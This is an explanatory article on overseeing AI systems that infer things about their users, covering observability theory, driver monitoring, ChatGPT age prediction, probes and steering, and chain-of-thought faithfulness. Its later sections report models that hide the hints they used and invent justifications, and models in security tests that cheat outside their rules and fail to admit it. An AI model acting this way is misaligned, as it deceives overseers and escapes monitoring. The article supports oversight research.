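# Human oversight of AI systems that monitor their users while their own internal states stay hidden

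## What does it mean for a system to observe people who cannot observe it?

Some AI systems estimate things about the people who use them, such as whether a driver is paying attention, how old a customer is, what mood a caller is in, or which argument might change someone's mind. Users can rarely see these estimates or learn what the system does with them. Human oversight of AI means having people watch, check and if necessary overrule automated systems. Oversight is harder when the system has information about its supervisor and the supervisor has no comparable way to get information about the system.

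New cars are an everyday example. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), all new passenger cars and vans in the EU must, since 7 July 2026, have a system that warns distracted drivers. The system usually uses a camera; the French government's information site, Service-Public, describes one behind the steering wheel. A separate system estimates sleepiness from the way the driver steers. The European Commission's technical rules require it to warn drivers once their sleepiness is equivalent to level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 to 9. So the car's software keeps some running estimate of the driver's state, but the driver gets only a light or a chime, and cannot tell from it whether the estimate had been just under the threshold for half an hour or a crosswind had pushed it over.

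The driver is the car's *operator*, in the older engineering sense of a person who uses, supervises or depends on a system. (AI companies often use "operator" differently, to mean a business that builds a product on someone else's model.) The running estimate is part of the car's *internal state*, meaning whatever a system holds at a given moment that affects what it does next, whether or not it appears in the output.

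The car and the driver can each observe the other only indirectly. The car estimates sleepiness from steering, and the driver has to infer that estimate from the warning. Engineers chose the car's sensors because they carry information about drivers, but they chose the warning to change what the driver does, and it carries information about the software only incidentally.

### Recovering a hidden state from outputs

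Control engineers have worked out when an outsider can infer a machine's state from its outputs. Rudolf Kalman's 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defines a system's state as the smallest set of numbers needed at one moment to predict its later behaviour. Outputs are whatever one can measure directly, such as a car's speed on its speedometer. A system is *completely observable* if measuring its outputs for a finite time is enough to determine the whole state. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gives an equivalent definition in which every distinct starting state produces a distinguishable series of outputs.

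Kalman's test applies to linear systems, in which the next state and the output are both weighted sums of the numbers in the present state. Write the state at time t as a list x(t) of n numbers, and the output as y(t). Then

x(t+1) = Ax(t)
y(t) = Cx(t)

where the matrix A holds the weights that carry the state from one step to the next, and C holds the weights that turn the state into an output. The first output is Cx(0), the next is CAx(0), then CA²x(0), and so on. Each is an equation in the same n unknowns. An observer can solve for all of them only if the equations hold n independent pieces of information, that is, only if the matrix that stacks C, CA, ..., CA^(n−1) has rank n. Waiting longer does not help, because every later row is a combination of rows already in the stack. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gave the test in essentially this form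 and showed that the rank counts how many of the state variables are observable.

A system with two numbers shows how this works. *Lamp* is the brightness of a warning lamp, and *score* is the software's estimate of the driver. The driver sees only the lamp, so C = [1 0]. Suppose first that A = [0.9 0; 0 0.5], with the semicolon separating the rows. At each step, lamp falls by a tenth and score halves, and neither affects the other. Then CA = [0.9 0], and the stack is [1 0; 0.9 0], which has rank 1 because score never affects what the driver sees. If A is instead [0.9 0.2; 0 0.5], a fifth of the score is added to the lamp at each step. CA becomes [0.9 0.2], and the rank rises to 2.

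| Starting values | Lamp readings, no leak | Lamp readings, with leak |
|---|---|---|
| lamp 10, score 4 | 10, 9, 8.1 | 10, 9.8, 9.22 |
| lamp 10, score 40 | 10, 9, 8.1 | 10, 17, 19.3 |

The leak lets the driver work out the score from two lamp readings. A lamp that starts at 10 would fall to 9 by itself. It fell only to 9.8, so the score added 0.8. Since a fifth of the score leaks through, the score was 4.

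Without the leak, the driver cannot work out the score, however patient or clever they are. Gilbert (1963) described such a system as having modes of behaviour that nobody can ascertain from the *available* outputs. The word "available" matters because a score that never affects the lamp, and so stays hidden from the driver, may still go into a log file that the manufacturer or an insurer reads.

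The rank test also doesn't measure how difficult it is to infer the score. If the leak shrinks from 0.2 to 0.002, the rank is still 2, but an error of 0.1 in the second lamp reading now shifts the inferred score by 50.

A larger problem for outsiders is that the calculation used A and C. Somebody who believes the leak is 0.4 rather than 0.2 will read the same lamp and calculate a score of 2 rather than 4. Further readings will never correct the mistake, because both combinations produce identical readings. Kalman's 1963 paper shows more generally that experiments that feed inputs into a linear system and measure its outputs can identify only the part that the inputs can reach and the outputs reveal. Even that part can be identified only up to a change of coordinates, the simplest being a change of scale. One of Kalman's examples is a circuit containing an inductor and a capacitor, with values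 matched so that, starting from rest, the current into the circuit always equals the applied voltage. Measured at its terminals, the circuit behaves like a plain resistor, even though the magnetic flux and electric charge inside it change.

### From equations to language models

Neural networks are not linear, so Kalman's theorem can guide thinking about them but proves nothing about them. Mathematicians later extended the rank test to smooth nonlinear systems. However, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* that the smoothness assumptions fail for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, so they studied the question for these models directly.

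A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through many layers of arithmetic, using weights fixed during training, and picks a next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. Liu and colleagues call them the model's "mental state", but say explicitly that they don't mean the model is sentient.

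In the simplest case their result is reassuring. The model's only memory is the text in front of it, and its activations are a fixed function of that text. If the user can see every token, then nothing about the state is hidden in principle, and anyone who also has the weights can recompute the activations exactly. (A user without the weights is back in the position of the driver who does not know A.)

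Providers commonly break the condition by placing a *system prompt*, a set of instructions the user does not see, before the conversation. Liu and colleagues tried 100 different hidden prompts, each one token long, on two openly available models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, and followed the output for up to 100 tokens. In the worst case, about 35% of the hidden states in GPT-2 and about 20% in LLaMA-2-7B produced exactly the same text. They also tried a design that keeps a hidden running record of the model's earlier computations. Even an observer who knew the starting prompt and lacked only one setting of that memory could not tell apart as many as 80% of the states in GPT-2 and 30% in LLaMA-2-7B.

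These models are small and old, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. A real system prompt can be pages long and probably affects the output more than one token does, but there are also vastly more possible system prompts than the 100 in the test. It still seems safe to conclude that once the provider can put something the user cannot see into the state, the visible text no longer determines what the state is.

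### Pilots who lost track of the mode

Even when a state is observable in Kalman's sense, the person in charge can miss it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, documented this well before language models existed.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where a computer had taken over control of the process and operators only supervised the computer. Companies install such a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. For the same reason, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for the drift that would have revealed it, until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge argued that if an operator must follow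 the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that a person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

An airliner's flight management system can fly most of a route by itself, in any of many modes, and it sometimes changes mode without a command from the crew. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a survey to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300. Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. In a simulator study without that weakness, the same researchers put 20 airline pilots through an aborted takeoff. Of these, 65% were unaware that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they did not switch it off. Only four pilots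 handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of the four said this was a matter of following procedure, without understanding what the automation was doing.

Sarter and Woods also describe a fatal crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. At that moment, the selection also switched the automation into open descent, a mode that left the engines at idle. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact.

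In these cases the output did include the mode, but the cockpit displayed it in small annunciations that a busy crew had to notice, combine and interpret. Sarter and Woods blame both opaque displays and pilots' faulty picture of how the modes worked. The faulty picture is the human version of not knowing A. They reported that pilots commonly asked what their automation was doing, why, and what it would do next, and they added a fourth question: "how in the world did we get into that mode?" The human-factors researcher Barshi traces such surprises through the aviation literature from 1989 to 2024 and concludes that people still struggle with the supervisory role.

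An AI system that models its operator is a harder case for oversight than cockpit automation. Designers of flight automation intended the crew to know which mode it was in, but the designers of a car or chatbot that models its user may not have intended that person to know what the system estimates about them.

### Ask, test or look inside

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* groups oversight by when it happens. Auditors examine a model before release, monitors follow it in use, and investigators review incidents afterward. At any of these stages, they have three ways to learn about a hidden state.

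People who cannot observe a chatbot's internal states can still ask it about itself. Many current models also write out a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written partly by researchers at several leading AI companies, recommends watching this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that the method misses some cases and may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring the chain of thought works better than monitoring a model's actions alone. In the lamp-and-score example, asking adds a row to C. If the answer accurately reports the score, the new row is [0 1] and the rank rises to 2 even without the leak. But a system could also compose its answer from things already visible. The new row might then be [0.7 0], and the rank would stay at 1 however fluent the answer is.

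People who cannot observe a system's internal state can still test it by varying the inputs and comparing the outputs. An auditor might ask a chatbot the same question while posing as a teenager and then as a pensioner. In a linear system, the choice of input cannot reveal an otherwise unobservable state, because each input adds a known amount to the output, which the observer can subtract. In a nonlinear system, the choice of input can help. Liu and colleagues searched for the input that would best distinguish between GPT-2's hidden prompts, and it cut the largest group of indistinguishable states to 1% of the total. However, they needed the model's weights to find this input, and it consisted of raw numbers that no user could type.

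Or they can read the activations directly. They can then see every value, but the thousands of numbers are unlabeled, and a concept such as "this user is tired" may not correspond to any single one. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one concept from activations, using examples where they already know the answer. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, the same kind of object as a row of C. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) notes that a probe can reveal what information a hidden state encodes, but not how that state is controlled or how it evolves.

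Researchers use *steering* to get evidence about what a state does. They add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and watch whether its behaviour changes. A probe would find the score in both versions of the lamp, but steering would distinguish them. If researchers raise the score by 10, the lamp gains 2 at the next step in the version with the leak and does not change in the other. Probing and steering both require access to the model's internals, which drivers and chatbot users do not normally have.

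## What do these systems infer about the people who use them?

Engineers build some systems to estimate things about their users. A car's distraction warning, for example, needs an estimate of where the driver is looking, and engineers designed every step that produces it. Chatbots mostly learned to make such estimates as a by-product of being trained to continue text and give helpful answers. Researchers later found information about the user's age, gender and education in the models' activations. A *user model* is a system's internal estimate of who the user is or what state the user is in, whether someone designed it or the system learned it on its own.

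A manufacturer that designs a user model at least knows that the model exists and what it should measure, but a learned user model can go unnoticed until somebody looks for it.

### From camera image to warning

Most camera systems that warn distracted drivers work in roughly the same way. A small camera films the driver's face, usually in infrared so that it also works at night. In each frame, software finds the face and eyes and calculates the driver's line of sight from the direction of the head and the position of the pupils. It then extends that line until it meets something on a stored map of the cabin, such as the windscreen, a mirror or the driver's lap.

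A timer then turns these frame-by-frame results into a crude attention score. The EU's technical rules require a warning once the driver has looked down and away from the road for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. The warning is a light plus a sound or vibration.

Suppose a driver on a motorway looks at a phone for three seconds, glances up for half a second, and looks down for another three. If the glance resets the timer, the count never reaches 3.5 seconds and the car stays silent. If the timer runs backward during the glance, the count falls to 2.5 and reaches 3.5 one second into the second look. As with the sleepiness warning, the driver sees only the result, and cannot tell whether a false warning came from the timer's rule or from an earlier problem, such as sunglasses hiding the pupils. EU law also requires these systems to delete their data immediately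 after processing, which protects drivers' privacy but leaves a driver who disputes a warning with no data to inspect.

Engineers can check the gaze estimate by asking test drivers to look at marked points in the cabin and comparing the estimate with those points. Researchers call such an independent standard *ground truth*. Ground truth for attention is harder to find, since a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

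### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's age predictor is also a designed system, but it works from behaviour. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service, and how long the account has existed. These signals can change, as OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, published at the feature's launch in January 2026, describes using the rollout to learn which ones improve accuracy.

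OpenAI's system automatically places ChatGPT users it estimates to be under 18 in a restricted version of the product, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version reduces content such as graphic violence and blocks some kinds of roleplay. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave when signing up.

An adult whose account moves into the teen version receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. The account settings show whether the user is categorized as under 18, but not how confident the prediction was or which signals it was based on. To correct a mistake, the user sends a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age only after the user provides this more reliable information.

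OpenAI's descriptions of its age-prediction feature give no error rates, although the help page says that the prediction is not perfect. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists the detection of teenagers who gave a false age among the things the public does not know. The only figure in circulation is second-hand, from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times took minors for adults in about 12% of cases. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so that would be up to 12 million people.

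ChatGPT's age-detection system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, but gives no error rate. If ChatGPT has 900 million adult users, even a 1% error rate would restrict nine million of them. OpenAI could lower that number by requiring stronger evidence before it restricts an account, but it would then miss more teenagers.

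In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews children's media, tried to trigger the predictor from outside. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then behaved like young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days about middle-school homework, locker combinations and puberty. Eventually they wrote that they were 13. No account was moved to the teen version. The test is too limited to estimate an error rate, because it covered few accounts for one week, and adults acting as children may not use ChatGPT the way children do. The predictor might also have moved the accounts if the test had run longer.

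The chatbot's replies, however, did take the stated age into account. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes one reply that said people at 13 can be at very different stages of growing. The language model was therefore writing for a 13-year-old while the account classifier still classified the same user as an adult, and the settings page displays only the classifier's result.

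### A user model that nobody designed

The language model in that test could easily infer the testers' age because they had typed it. But a model can also infer things from hints that users never meant to give. One plausible reason is that children and pensioners write differently and ask for different things, so a network predicts text better if it tracks who is writing.

The main early evidence comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model whose weights Meta had released, to see whether it inferred a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

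The researchers first needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They could not find a suitable collection of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and an imaginary user. They would tell the model, for example, that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect this. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the finished text. Its guesses matched the assigned labels for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could not reliably judge education unless the conversation stated it.

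Next they trained probes. After the user's last message, they added the start of a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at that point. Each layer gives a list x of 5,120 numbers. The probe converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here θ is the list of weights and σ is the function that does the conversion. Each probe separates one group, such as older adults or adolescents, from everyone else. Chen and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

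A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also steered the model. While it wrote an answer, they changed the activations in ten of its layers from x to x + Nv, where v is a direction taken from a probe's weights and N sets the strength. For each attribute, they used 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For gender, they produced one answer while steering toward "female" and another while steering toward "male", then asked GPT-4 to tell which was which, a task where guessing would succeed half the time.

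The best probes for reading were not the best for steering, so the team trained a second set of "control" probes on activations from the end of the user's message, without the added sentence.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes: accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading probes: steering success | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
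| Control probes: steering success | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

A user would want to know about some of the changes. When someone asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Steering shows that a direction can change the answers, but not that the model uses that direction in an ordinary conversation. The researchers also chose questions where they expected an effect. In 2025, Chen, Wu and colleagues from the same group addressed this gap in *What Kind of User Are You?* They found directions for the same four attributes in several openly available chatbots, and used causal mediation analysis to estimate how much of a cue's effect on the answer passes through a particular internal quantity. The results suggest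 that the user model helps determine the responses.

### Stereotypes that outlast a correction

Users may not be able to correct a chatbot's wrong guess about them by telling it the truth. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote artificial conversations containing stereotypical cues to a user's demographic group, then examined models' activations and their answers to questions about the user. The models inferred group membership from the cues, and for a number of groups the inference persisted even after the user explicitly identified with a different group.

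This matters in practice because earlier research found that models can give worse answers to people they associate with minority groups. A user who states their identity and gets a polite acknowledgement could reasonably assume that the model has dropped its earlier inference, even though that inference still affects its advice.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the problem by using a trained probe to steer the model's activations toward the user's stated identity. Users who can only type messages to the model cannot do this.

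### How much of this is already in the text?

Probe accuracies above 90% may be weaker evidence of a user model than they appear, because a classifier without access to the model's internals can do about as well. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on Chen and colleagues' conversations, using only short sequences from the text as input. It scored between 92% and 98%, and the accuracy of every reading probe fell within the classifier's margin of error.

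The likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues had told the language models that generated the conversations to make the attribute show, so the wording reveals it. They took the general rise in accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text, but deeper layers might just rearrange the same clues into a form that a weighted sum can use more easily. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. The steering results are better evidence, since a classifier that uses only the text cannot alter a model's answers.

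Real conversations contain fewer clues. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on conversations from real users, and the probes mostly beat simple baselines, but only in some of the later layers. The study also tested how well Kimi K2.6, a frontier reasoning model, could state users' attributes, using F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Compared with always guessing the most common group, Kimi did better for gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9), but worse for age (50.5 against 52.8) and much worse for education (33.0 against 59.7). Even extremely capable models can be poor at guessing a user's education from a chat, perhaps because the chat often doesn't contain the answer.

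All these comparisons use the real or assigned attribute as ground truth. For oversight, what the model has inferred may matter more, whether or not it is correct. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore used the model's own answers as the standard. They gave three open models about 58,000 conversations, a mixture of real chats and adversarial prompts, and asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user. They then trained a method to compress the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers, so that a second copy of the model that had never seen the conversation would give the same answers about the user when they added those numbers to its activations.

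The questions covered 13 attributes, including the user's perceived emotional state (neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited), their trust in AI and whether their intentions were benign. The estimate of the user's emotion is separate from the emotion-related directions that can steer a model's own behaviour. When the researchers shifted the inferred intent of Llama-3.1-8B's user toward benign, the model refused 62% of the same harmful requests, down from 98%.

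Holmov and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on prompts with explicit cues added, as earlier work had done. Their F1 scores were 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the main collection, where probes trained on the models' own answers reached about 0.7. Part of the drop is probably because the explicit probes learned to detect the cue but were then tested on predicting the model's opinion. Still, a probe built on artificial users may not work on real ones.

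The average of all the compressed user models gives an idea of who each model assumes it is talking to before it learns anything specific. For all three models, this default user was a middle-income European man who was apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. Confidence was high only for the good intentions, and a different set of conversations might well produce a different default.

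### What a dashboard shows

Chen and colleagues built their probes into a chatbot interface called TalkTuner. A panel beside the chat shows users the four attributes, each with the most likely category and a percentage. The attributes start as "unknown" and change as the conversation goes on. Users can pin an attribute, for example by setting gender to male. The system then steers the model to match and rewrites its answer.

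Nineteen people tried a dashboard that showed them a chatbot's model of its user and let them change it, while they asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Many liked the dashboard, and eight were surprised that the user model existed or that it was so accurate. Five found the model uncomfortable to see. Nearly half used the controls to uncover biased answers. One participant asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low, and got an 8-day itinerary. Three reported more detailed answers after they set their gender to male.

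After six turns, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. A panel that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women. The study was meant mainly to explore a design, and its sample is too small and uniform to show how accurate the probes would be for the public.

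A panel can misidentify the user and still correctly show what the model has inferred. TalkTuner classified one man as female, which helped explain why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. A panel could also be correct about the user without explaining the chatbot's advice, if a probe identified a woman from her wording but the model did not use her gender.

The percentage is the probe's confidence, and the model may contain no equivalent number. TalkTuner's reading probes also depend on the added sentence about the user, so they measure the model just after it has been prompted to consider the attribute being measured. The control probes detected nearly as much information without that prompt, which is some reassurance, though Garg's objection about wording applies to them too.

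Pinning gives users a partial check. If changing the gender setting changes an answer, the gender direction can affect that answer. But steering one attribute can also affect others. When Holmov and colleagues steered one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, they flipped the model's answers about that attribute 78% of the time and its answers about the others 37% of the time. A user who changes "income" and gets a different holiday suggestion may also have changed the model's estimate of their education.

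TalkTuner has no controls for mood, intentions or susceptibility to persuasion, so users can't pin them. Chen and colleagues included a non-binary gender category but removed it after finding that the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Holmov and colleagues' longer list has the same basic limitation, because the researchers decided in advance what to ask about.

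The labels can mislead even when the probes work. Holmov and colleagues found that four of their directions were almost the same: adversarial to benign intent, distrust to trust in AI, low to high tolerance of AI errors, and hostile to conversational manner. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical directions. A dashboard that displayed the four separately would mostly show one quantity under four names, and a user who was merely sceptical of AI might register as someone with bad intentions. The overlap could partly come from the data, since more than half of the conversations were adversarial prompts, in which hostility and bad intentions probably often occur together.

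## Does a model's stated reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Most chatbot users have no dashboard like TalkTuner, but many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If a chatbot leaves out the direct flights to Hawaii because it has inferred that the user is poor, its chain of thought might include that inference. Whether it does depends on *faithfulness*, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

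Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers usually don't know what produced the model's answer. In the most common method, they therefore introduce a cause themselves.

### The hint test

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. The *faithfulness rate* is the share of these changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

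Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and researchers then repeat each one with a hint pointing to an option the model did not choose. The model switches to the hinted option on 50 questions and mentions the hint in its reasoning on 15 of those. The faithfulness rate is 15/50, or 30%. The rate excludes the other 150 questions because the hint did not change the model's answers, so there was no influence to disclose.

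Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples at the start of the prompt so that the right answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often on new questions. Their explanations gave other reasons for choosing A and did not mention the pattern.

Models also change their answers between runs for no particular reason. If 10 of the 50 switches in the example would have happened without a hint, the hint caused only 40, and 15 out of 40 is 38%. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI corrects for this. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and keeps the question only if the hinted answer is clearly more common with the hint. It uses 60% of the runs to make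 that decision and calculates the result from the rest, because otherwise the chance results that got a question accepted would also inflate its score. Before this correction, one OpenAI test was counting random errors as behavior the monitor had missed. The model had mostly stopped doing what the test was looking for, so it wrongly appeared to be getting harder to monitor during training.

A low faithfulness rate shows that the model's stated reasoning omits real causes of its answers. A high rate is weaker evidence that the reasoning is accurate, because the reasoning can mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else that led to the answer.

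### How often models mention the hint

In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried the test on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Averaged across hint types, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and R1's did in 39%. When the prompt stated that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system and then gave the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving hints out to save space.

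The Anthropic researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time. But in most test scenarios their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and often included an invented argument for the wrong answer. Training Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems raised faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

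Those results are for models from early 2025. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 newer or comparable open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 498 exam-style questions with six types of misleading hint. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

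| | Final answer mentions hint | Final answer omits hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning omits hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The reasoning contained a hint-related word in about 88% of cases, and the final answer did in about 33%. Models differed a lot. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used such words in its reasoning in 93% of 819 cases but never in its final answer. For Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of cases had such words in the reasoning but not in the answer.

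The figures of 25% and 88%, a year apart, don't show that faithfulness rose, because Young's keyword count is a much looser standard than Anthropic's. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for A on other grounds still counts as faithful, and words on Young's list such as "source" and "pattern" can turn up in a long text by accident. Young also counted every answer that matched a misleading hint, including mistakes the model might have made anyway.

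Measured faithfulness can depend more on the standard used than on the model tested. In a companion study of the same data, Young had a language model judge the reasoning, and it rated 53.9% of the cases with a professor hint as faithful, while the keyword count found that 97.6% of such cases mentioned the professor somewhere. Young found that changing the classifier alone could move the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points, so published faithfulness rates from different teams are barely comparable.

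The gap between reasoning and answer is more reliable, because Young searched both for the same words, although the reasoning is usually much longer and so has more chances to contain a match. OpenAI found a similar gap when it asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors learned more from the reasoning a model wrote before replying than from the reply itself. Users of products that display only the answer don't see this more informative text.

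### Explanations of a calculation that did not happen

The hint test detects omissions, but an explanation can also contain steps that the model never carried out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, found by tracing how activations inside the model influence one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

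A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people but learned to do addition separately, by whatever method worked, and nothing in training forced the two to match. The tracing method is an approximation that captures only part of the computation. The model also gave this explanation after answering, so the result does not show that reasoning written *before* an answer is equally detached from it.

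Lindsey and colleagues found one case in which a model's written steps didn't show how it had reached its answer. They asked the model for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and mentioned in the prompt that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out its steps, giving the cosine as about 0.8, but its activations indicated that it had got the 0.8 by working backward from the user's 4. Someone reading the steps would think the model had independently confirmed the user's answer.

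### Cheating in security tests

Hints and trick questions are artificial, so they may not show whether models also leave out things that nobody planted. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence from its own security tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, within rules about what it may attack. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI counted it as cheating if a model went outside those limits, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer it was running on.

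To find the cheating, AISI had another language model review each run, including the reasoning and every action. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand. It may still have missed some, so the counts are minimums. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each and that all five cheated in some runs.

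When asked afterward whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI cautions that some of this may be misunderstanding, because models that acknowledged an action often described it as allowed. Wrongly describing an action as allowed is a less serious failure than leaving it out. If a model reports that it searched the internet and says the rules permitted this, a supervisor who knows the rules can correct it, which isn't possible when the reply omits the search.

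Reading the models' reasoning did not solve the problem, because they often wrote nothing there about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. In other runs, a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning. The monitor was probably also more likely to catch cheating that the reasoning discussed. If so, cheating that goes unmentioned is more common than these results suggest.

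More recent models sometimes do disclose relevant reasoning in this situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, reports later tests by AISI in simulated environments. In a subset of runs selected as likely to provoke violations, the model's reasoning considered the limits of the task every time, but the model still often attacked targets outside those limits. A monitor reading the reasoning would at least have had some warning.

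### Reasoning that the model needs to write down

METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, replied to the hint studies in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. METR agreed that nobody should take the reasoning text as a complete and accurate record. But it argued that someone monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour needs only enough information to notice the behaviour.

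METR's argument depends on how language models compute. A model performs a limited number of sequential steps for each token it writes. Using a hint such as "the answer is A" takes so few steps that the model can do it without leaving any trace in the text. A problem that requires a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, can take more than the model can perform for one token. The model then has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. The text is part of the computation, and the model would fail the task without it.

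To test this, METR reused Anthropic's setup but made the hints harder to use, so the model had to work something out before a hint gave it the answer. With these harder hints, the model's written reasoning almost always showed it working on them. The Anthropic researchers had raised the same possibility, noting that their questions were not difficult enough to require written reasoning.

Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its stated reasoning is not fully faithful, but anyone who knows that fact can still follow it. They therefore prefer to measure *monitorability*, meaning how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe.

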